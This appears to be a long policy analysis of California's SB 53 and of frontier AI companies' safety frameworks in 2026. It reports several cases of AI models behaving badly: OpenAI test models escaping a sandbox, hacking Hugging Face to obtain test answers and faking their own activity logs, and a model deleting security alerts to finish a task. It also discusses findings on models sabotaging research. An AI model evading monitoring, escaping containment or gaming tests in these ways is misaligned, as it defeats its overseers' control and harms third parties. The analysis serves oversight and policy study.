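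These figures count a small edit and the loss of the pause commitment as one change each, so they do not measure how much safety Anthropic gave up. They are also approximate, because one of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding under Zhu's rules and only Zhu checked the results by hand. When other models recoded a sample, their results often differed on whether the company had identified a change fully or only in part. Anthropic could have made the changes much easier to identify by publishing a marked-up copy of this rewrite, its largest, as it does for smaller revisions.

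### Why SB 53 did not stop the change

SB 53's duties to follow a framework and justify changes to it applied to the FCF, not to the voluntary RSP that Anthropic rewrote.

The result would have been much the same if Anthropic had filed the RSP instead. Anthropic published the new version and its reasons immediately, so it would have met the 30-day deadline. "Our rivals might not do the same" would have been a sufficient reason. The law does not require a list of changes, so the justification would probably have been adequate even though Anthropic left 27 changes unidentified. Zhu proposes closing this gap by requiring developers to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

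Filing the RSP would have made the pause commitment enforceable from 1 January to 24 February 2026. That would have mattered only if Anthropic had gone ahead with a model during those weeks without the safeguards the commitment required, and in the company's view, none of its models had reached the point where the commitment would apply. California could have stopped Anthropic from ending the commitment with a law that forbade developers to weaken a commitment without a regulator's approval, or one that required every developer to pause under the same conditions, but it passed neither.

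If Anthropic knowingly misdescribed its safeguards in a Risk Report under its voluntary RSP, California could probably sue under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, even though no law required the report. But the ban doesn't stop a company from openly abandoning a promise, because doing so isn't misleading.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment publicly, which is consistent with its narrow claim in December that companies could no longer abandon their commitments "quietly". But its own policy already required it to publish changes by the date they took effect, so little of this openness can be attributed to SB 53.

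The law may have encouraged Anthropic to keep its most demanding promises out of the FCF, because breaking promises made there could bring a penalty. No public evidence shows that Anthropic reasoned this way. If it did, merging the two documents might have led it to drop the commitment two months earlier.

### The case for dropping the commitment

Anthropic gave three main reasons for ending its pause commitment. It had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected, governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and one company might not be able to meet the highest safety standards alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that the top security level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily,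 but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

That counts in Anthropic's favour, since a diluted standard would have been harder for outsiders to notice than a missing promise. But it does not explain why Anthropic had to drop the promise before reaching those levels. The company had met the ASL-3 standard at what it called reasonable cost, and it wrote that the RSP had pushed it to develop better safeguards. By its own account, the commitment had worked at ASL-3, the only higher level tested so far.

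Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argued that the old policy could distort the company's judgement. Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Suppose Anthropic's researchers think a model is about as likely as not to have crossed a threshold. The company may lose months of sales if they decide that it has, but loses nothing if they decide that it has not. Even conscientious people may then demand more evidence before deciding that the model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

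Anthropic was already facing this problem by February 2026. Two weeks before publishing version 3.0, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In the same post, it admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. Despite concluding that the model had not crossed the threshold, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for its most capable models.

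Dropping the pause commitment reduces the pressure on Anthropic to judge that a model has not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it has would now have less serious consequences. But Anthropic could also have reduced that pressure by letting an independent body make the judgment, which would have kept the pause and removed the conflict of interest. Independent judgment would not have solved the problem that no single company can build some of the safeguards, so the argument based on that problem is the stronger of Karnofsky's two main arguments.

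Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, put more weight on competition. He told TIME, as quoted by Gallagher, that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's policy similarly states that if a careful developer paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.

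Advocates of a transparency law predicted that competition would erode safety commitments, and this is an unusual case of it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because it expected to have to choose between pausing and falling behind a rival, though it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It could have waited until then, because the old competitor clause already gave it a way out. Using that clause would have required Anthropic to acknowledge publicly that it was lowering its safeguards because of a specific rival. The new policy partly preserves this check by requiring Anthropic to explain in a Risk Report when it relies on comparisons with competitors.

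In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky responded to the complaint that Anthropic had broken a binding promise. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the RSP and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to keep its commitments. He is right about the text, but that impression was useful to Anthropic, which presented the RSP as a promise strong enough for rivals to copy and governments to build on. The pause commitment was never much of a commitment device if the company could remove it whenever it expected compliance to become burdensome.

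### The critics

Williams and Freund grew less critical of the new policy as they studied it, but they still wanted Anthropic to push harder for regulation. The company has since made more ambitious proposals. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it replaced them with a rigorous federal regime.

Gallagher agrees with Anthropic about the underlying problem, writing that the RSP failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone". She objects more to the combination of the two changes. Anthropic supported a law that would make companies keep their published promises, put its detailed promises in a document the law did not cover, and then weakened that document. She expects other companies to follow if even the most safety-conscious one responds to legislation by minimising its commitments.

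The criticism grew on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the end of the pause commitment. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

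The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they presumably did not all object to the same thing. Still, the statement shows that an open retreat can damage a company's reputation even nine months later. It came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when a company cares a great deal about its reputation, but Anthropic did not restore the commitment.

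### Revisions since February

By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. It described version 3.1, in April, as mostly a clarification. Zhu found that this version retained 56 of 61 commitments, weakened four and added one, all visible in the marked-up copy. One addition answered readers who thought version 3.0 ruled out voluntary pauses. Anthropic wrote that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, states that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, which is not a commitment to do so.

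Other revisions strengthened outside oversight. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an external review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public report. It also cuts the required internal audience for a completely unredacted report from all regular staff to at least 200 employees, because the company had grown and some of the information was highly sensitive.

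The most important edits concerned the threshold for automated AI research, which also determines whether a model counts as highly capable. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation as a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. For example, if models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, measured in effective computing power, they would have to improve by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

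Anthropic also specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely prevent a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, and they bring it back to normal. AI has then doubled the speed of research, but the overall trend has not changed. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and that a steady trend is not a sign of it. This fits the rule's purpose, but it means AI could be doing much of the company's research before the threshold is met.

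### METR's review and the November delay

In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR tested how reliable Anthropic's disclosures were. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI assistance with research probably accounted for most of the increase. In a separate review, it found that Anthropic had understated this acceleration in its August risk report.

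SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish that risk report or to let METR examine it. The public got the report because of Anthropic's voluntary policy, and METR found a problem with it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of that evidence. SB 53's good-faith exemption would also make it hard for California to penalise the understatement.

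On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, which counted because the policy includes the words "or expect". A threshold based only on progress observed from current models would not yet have applied.

The disclosure gives some support to Karnofsky's argument. Once crossing the threshold no longer triggered an automatic pause, Anthropic was willing to announce, based on a forecast, that it had crossed it. The August report is evidence against the argument, because the company had understated the acceleration even though it had already dropped the pause commitment. The understatement could have been an honest mistake, but it could also have resulted from other pressures, such as the coming share sale or a wish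 not to alarm regulators.

Anthropic did later pause, at least briefly. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and began experimenting with a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

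Holding back models until their filters improve is very close to what the old RSP required. Anthropic did this without a binding commitment or legal duty, which counts against the view that it dropped the pause commitment simply because it would never slow down. But Anthropic has given up little so far. Smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

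Under the old commitment, Anthropic would have had to wait until it had established that its security was sufficient. Now the company decides how much improvement is enough. If it resumes training in January before finishing the work, SB 53 will not require it to explain why.

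## The first alleged breaches under SB 53: OpenAI and Google in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy openly. OpenAI and Google left their frameworks unchanged, but the Midas Project accused both companies of releasing models in February 2026 without following those frameworks. Both companies defended their conduct, and no authority has ruled on either case.

### OpenAI's first High rating for cybersecurity

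OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February. Fortune (2026) reported the same day that Altman had called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model could automate serious attacks, but it could not rule this out. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three hacking tests that a model must pass before OpenAI will consider it High, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass them all. In the most realistic test, the model had to attack simulated computer networks. It succeeded at least once in 16 attempts in 12 of the 15 scenarios, while its predecessor did so in eight.

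OpenAI added protections against hackers who might misuse the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests and monitoring how customers used it. The dispute is instead about the danger that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could use strong hacking skills against the company that runs it.

In one of the tests, the model set off alerts while attacking a simulated network, and the alerts stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to get into the network's security monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. The testers had told it to attack, so this isn't evidence of misalignment. But a misaligned model with the same skills might be able to disable the systems OpenAI uses to monitor it.

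### The disputed sentence

Five days after the release, Nolan (2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group argued that the High rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before releasing the model.

The allegation rests on one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework, which covers models that reach High in cybersecurity:

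| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| Associated risks | More and larger cyberattacks. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's technical safeguards could undermine its control of all other risks |
| Safeguards | Strong security, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", and help with cyberdefence |

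Autonomy appears in the column on risks but not in the column on safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when a model combines High cybersecurity with long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause the kind of harm associated with a High rating. If the attack requires tricking people, the model must be able to do that too.

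OpenAI's reading makes some sense because the misalignment safeguards seem to respond to the second risk in the table, which depends on autonomy. A model that can hack but can't work alone for long may be unable to escape or sabotage research. The framework also describes the safeguards as "guidelines", which staff are supposed to choose by working out how harm could occur in a particular deployment.

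Other parts of the framework favour the Midas Project's reading:

- The row has a single threshold, which concerns hacking alone, and the sentence on misalignment safeguards begins with the word "Require".
- A separate entry on long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any category. If the sentence in the cybersecurity row applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that entry.
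- An appendix lists ways to establish that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. One is to show through testing that the model cannot act autonomously.

The appendix is the biggest problem for OpenAI. It treats a lack of autonomy as one way to meet the requirement, so OpenAI would have to demonstrate that lack and couldn't use it as a reason to skip the requirement. The Midas Project therefore has the better reading, though a court might disagree.

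Several outside readers agreed with the group. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also found the language unambiguous. All three knew about the dispute when they read the sentence, but Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch wrote about it ten months before the dispute, when he had no stake in it. His April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as "the only category that triggers safeguards" of this kind and mentioned no second condition. He made the remark in passing, so he may not have considered autonomy at all.

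### Whether the model was autonomous

Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed grounds for thinking that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts had confirmed this, including the Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who oversee the framework. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, which is why it needed proxies.

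The other evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks set by the security company Irregular, which required planning and recovery from errors. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

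OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had not seen evidence of autonomy. The framework does not clearly require the same caution in both cases. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the misalignment safeguards would have been required even under its own reading of the framework.

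OpenAI did not claim to have safeguards that met the standard. It had been monitoring its internal use of coding models for five months, but the monitors reviewed the models' actions only afterwards, so they could not block them. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, though it thought the results suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment.

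Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, partly supported that view. It found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted covertly but was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models and human practitioners. Apollo used short tasks and told the model to do damage, so the results do not show that it would sabotage research unprompted or avoid detection.

### OpenAI's denial and its later framework

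OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own plans and change them as needed.

Johnston's point also makes it less likely that any breach was deliberate. Before the release, OpenAI could lawfully have added the words "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column and published a short justification, which would have removed most of the problem. More likely, OpenAI noticed the gap between its framework and its practice late, or had always read the sentence its own way.

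California Attorney General Rob Bonta appears to have taken no public action over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). When he sued OpenAI in November, his office accused the company of knowingly developing and testing models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). That resembles the Midas Project's complaint, but Bonta's office presented the suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents, not to the release.

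If OpenAI's note explained what the framework had always meant, SB 53 did not require an amendment. If the note changed a material requirement, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a modified framework with a justification. Counting from the release, that deadline fell on 7 March. The note arguably supplied a justification, but OpenAI did not amend the framework's text. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post about a later model, still linked to the April 2025 version.

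By then OpenAI had changed which document the law applied to. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document for its legal obligations, as Anthropic had done in December. This document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is now OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and does not contain the disputed sentence. In its section on losing control of a model, OpenAI describes most of the risk tiers as "exploratory" and promises mitigations "as appropriate". The framework covers internal use, but only "in some cases".

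If OpenAI made the same decision about a new model today, critics would find it harder to allege a breach of SB 53 because they could no longer point to a sentence in the official framework. They could still argue that the old framework counts, since OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together describe" its practices, or that the company had misled the public about following it. OpenAI did not mention the February dispute or the missing requirement when it announced the new framework. The omission may be unrelated to the dispute, since the new framework also serves as a summary for the EU's code of practice and is much less detailed throughout.

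### Google's updated Deep Think

On 12 February, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning before it answers. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Gallagher argues that this result called for new safety tests. Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found no reason to hold the update back.

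The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher took this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, people had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, and the public account of Google's replies comes from the group that accused it. The two scores also aren't directly comparable, because extra reasoning time alone can raise a model's score. Skill at abstract puzzles is weak evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon. But Google's promise covers any material increase in performance, and a rise of more than 50 percentage points is hard to call immaterial.

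Google's second answer may mean that it kept this promise. The sentence Gallagher quotes commits the company to run evaluations, not to publish them. SB 53 goes further, because it requires a public report by the release date for any new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Whether Google owed such a report depends on what Deep Think was running on:

| Model behind Deep Think on 12 February | What SB 53 would require |
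|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, unchanged but with more time to reason | Probably no new report |
| Gemini 3 Pro with further training | A new report if the modification was substantial |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, or an early version of it | A report by 12 February, a week before Google published the model card |

The act does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each company to explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Google's test for running new evaluations would be a natural choice, and Deep Think seems to meet it, but the law lets Google choose a different test.

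If Deep Think was running on a new model, Google's first answer was also wrong. That could breach SB 53's ban on false statements, but a spokesperson who reasonably relied on mistaken information from colleagues would have a good defence. Google could resolve most of these questions by disclosing which model it used. Outsiders cannot easily find out, and there is no public sign that the Attorney General has asked.

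### Who decides what a framework means

Before a release, OpenAI interprets its own Preparedness Framework, and nobody outside the company has to agree with its reading. Its Safety Advisory Group settles any ambiguity about whether the framework covers a model and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without consulting them. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

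The Attorney General can sue after a release, but SB 53 gives the court no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would count against OpenAI, but they may also hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain. A ruling could take years, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.3-Codex when the Midas Project made its allegation.

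This gives companies a reason to prefer the cheaper reading. If the Attorney General sued over one in five disputed readings and won half of those cases, the expected fine would be at most $100,000 per violation. Better safeguards can cost far more. In August, OpenAI described a monitoring system that can alert staff to suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes and needs about 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. At that rate, a company that spends $100 million running its models would pay about $20 million to monitor them.

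SB 53 still made some difference. In OpenAI's case, it turned an argument about wording into a possible legal violation, and Nolan reported that fines could run into millions of dollars. It also gave a national magazine a reason to cover the argument within five days, whereas xAI's breach of its own limit took about a month to reach the press in 2025. In Google's case, the law supports a claim that the company's own promise may not support, because the law requires publication as well as testing.

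The law may also have encouraged OpenAI to be candid. The company wrote at the start of the system card that the High rating meant "activating the associated safeguards". Without the later note, that sentence could have misled readers about the misalignment safeguards, and a misleading statement would have been a separate violation. But OpenAI published system cards before the law required them, so it might have included the note anyway.

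California could give reviewers the power to settle such questions in advance, much as the Justice Department can tell companies how it views a planned agreement with competitors. The reviewers would need technical expertise, and a slow answer could delay a safe model for weeks. A less burdensome rule would require a company to publish any disputed interpretation some weeks before relying on it, rather than on the day of the release as OpenAI did, so that outsiders could object while the company could still change course.

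OpenAI's unclear sentence became an issue again in July. After the company's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards.

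## OpenAI's July 2026 incident and its request for a stronger law

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, whereas the February complaints concerned models that customers could already use.

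Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were behind it. SB 53 apparently did not require that disclosure, or even a confidential report to the state.

### Why California required no report

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it within 24 hours. The duty covers unreleased models too, because the act defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. But only four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents.

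| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The July incident |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No sign of harm on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
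| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

The fourth category is the closest fit. The law excludes tests designed to bring out deception, but OpenAI's test measured hacking. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. METR, which investigated the incident with the research group Redwood Research, found that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. The state could have argued that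 this was deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, though it would also have had to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. State officials took the opposite view, and no court appears to have considered the question.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, complained at the same hearing that SB 53 leaves "gaping holes" in what the state can learn about cyberattacks. She pointed out that an attack can be very serious without causing a billion dollars in damage. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

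The San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that legislators had narrowed the definition so that developers had to report hacking only when physical harm occurs. That duty seems to concern break-ins at the developer, so even the earlier wording might not have covered an attack by a developer's models on someone else.

Even a reportable incident can stay out of public view. Developers send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes. The public gets only anonymised summaries. SB 53 requires a public transparency report only when a company releases a model, so OpenAI could have trained, tested and retired the prototype without the public learning that it existed.

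Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the bill would at least have started California toward requiring audits and requiring developers to prevent such losses of control.

### Whether the models had reached the Critical level

The incident also raised the question of whether OpenAI had ignored a promise to stop. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things without human help:

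- find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard when it published the framework in April 2025, but it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

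In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026), several experts argued that the models had already met the Critical criteria. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the prototype met them. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed, on a plain reading of the criteria, but acknowledged that the flaws the models exploited might not have covered "all severity levels".

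Johnston's doubt affects only the first route to a Critical rating. The experts have a better case on the second route, since OpenAI itself wrote that the incident showed models could exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems". OpenAI could still dispute that Hugging Face was a hardened target. The models' reduced safeguards would not be a valid objection, because the framework rates models by what they can do when they rarely refuse.

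OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. On 28 July the company wrote that it had deactivated the prototype and that its safety bodies would review the matter under the Preparedness Framework once the investigation ended.

OpenAI gave a partial answer on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), where it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. This gives OpenAI's position on Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, but not on the prototype. In a longer statement on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and described the prototype as comparable in scale to Sol, but did not rate it.

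OpenAI deactivated the prototype, which is roughly what a Critical rating would have required, but only after the attack. The promise to halt is useful mainly if the company rates a model before the model does damage.

OpenAI took the Critical level more seriously with its next model, Astra, which had played no part in the attack. In the same August post, it said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and let other work continue. Whether that kept the promise to halt depends on whether the new controls amount to a Critical standard, which OpenAI had still not added to its framework.

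The attack also weakened OpenAI's February defence that its misalignment safeguards were required only for models capable of long-range autonomy. The models in July reportedly worked on their own for days, so even on OpenAI's reading the safeguards were probably required, unless a test does not count as "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not been running its monitors on these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

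California would have struggled to enforce OpenAI's promise to halt development. By July, OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 was the Frontier Governance Framework. It defines its highest cybersecurity tier in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, but it doesn't require OpenAI to stop development, only to refrain from deploying a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. The promise to halt stayed in the Preparedness Framework, which Nolan describes as voluntary. Anthropic had likewise kept its pause commitment in a document the law didn't cover.

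### Promises about models outsiders cannot see

An internal team at OpenAI had noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what those signs meant. If SB 53 had required developers to report such signs within 15 days, OpenAI's report would have been due around mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But a company can report only what it recognises, so a reporting duty would have done little here unless OpenAI was also monitoring its tests properly.

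Anthropic's experience also shows that one company's disclosure can help another find similar problems, whether or not anyone is punished. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the California hearing that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the company to review about 141,000 of its own test logs. The review found three cases in which Anthropic's models had got into the systems of real organisations, which the company had not noticed when it ran the tests. Guru said an outside partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, so they had not broken out of a test environment.

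Outsiders have no comparable way to investigate. METR and Redwood Research could examine the incident only because OpenAI gave them access, and they accepted strict limits. Mission Local reports that their study covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. John Lindsay of OpenAI told legislators that the investigation was not a "mark your own homework exercise". That is fair about the models' behaviour, which the outside groups analysed independently, but OpenAI kept the job of assessing its own conduct largely for itself.

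A promise about an internal model is therefore much easier to break undetected than one about a product. Customers can test a released model and compare it with the company's claims. For an internal model, detection depends on employees, invited investigators or a victim who notices. Because discovery is so unlikely, penalties would have to be much larger to deter a breach.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

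On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team published a request to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. It wanted California to:

- extend the law to frontier models that are still in training or under evaluation
- require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information
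- strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout development, so that models cannot get around a company's internal controls.

This would cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face. But the definition of a serious incident is still narrow and might exclude a model that escaped its test environment without threatening anyone's confidential information. The request, as reported, also would not make a promise to halt development enforceable.

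OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the letter OpenAI sent to Newsom that August, in which the company warned about the cost of complying with state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." OpenAI supported the bill only after Newsom had signed it. Calvin, who remembered the company's conduct at the time, called its description of itself as a supporter "a little funny". He still welcomed its request for a stronger law, because policymakers are often surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

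The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and no such amendment appears to have passed. Neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's spokesperson responded when Politico asked about the request. Newsom's spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The bill that Bonta and a state senator have since introduced would instead set "speed limits" on AI development.

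Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has also called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development. He expects an opportunity in early 2027, when a new Congress arrives.

### Why OpenAI might have changed its mind

The timing of the request fits the collective-action argument. On 18 August, OpenAI described the delays and extra monitoring that came with its new safeguards. It had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It had also begun monitoring all such training and all tests in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. Three days later, it asked California to make monitoring compulsory for its competitors as well. In the table of payoffs for developers A and B, OpenAI was in the position of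 the company that keeps its safeguards while its rival is free to drop them.

A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web made a similar argument for government intervention. The employee said that only the leaders are in a position to ease off, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

Other parts of the story fit less well. OpenAI slowed down before any law or agreement bound its rivals, which a company in a simple prisoner's dilemma would not do. The incident had probably changed its payoffs, because a second attack could have hurt it far more than a few weeks' delay. And if OpenAI already believed in 2025 that competition made safeguards hard to sustain alone, it had a good reason to support SB 53 then. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, made the same criticism: "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense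 guardrails."

OpenAI's reversal is therefore stronger evidence that the problem exists than that disclosure solves it. SB 53 did not bring the incident to light, and OpenAI responded by asking for a mandatory safeguard, which would change the character of the law. In August, Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defended SB 53 for relying on disclosure and incident reports, which leave companies room to experiment. A general duty to monitor would still leave some of that room if the state let companies choose the method.

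### Whether developers support these laws for their own benefit

Critics suspect that OpenAI wants to burden its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a "moat" around established developers, because newer companies would also have to pay for safety teams, monitoring technology and review committees. OpenAI made much the same argument in its letter to Newsom a year earlier.

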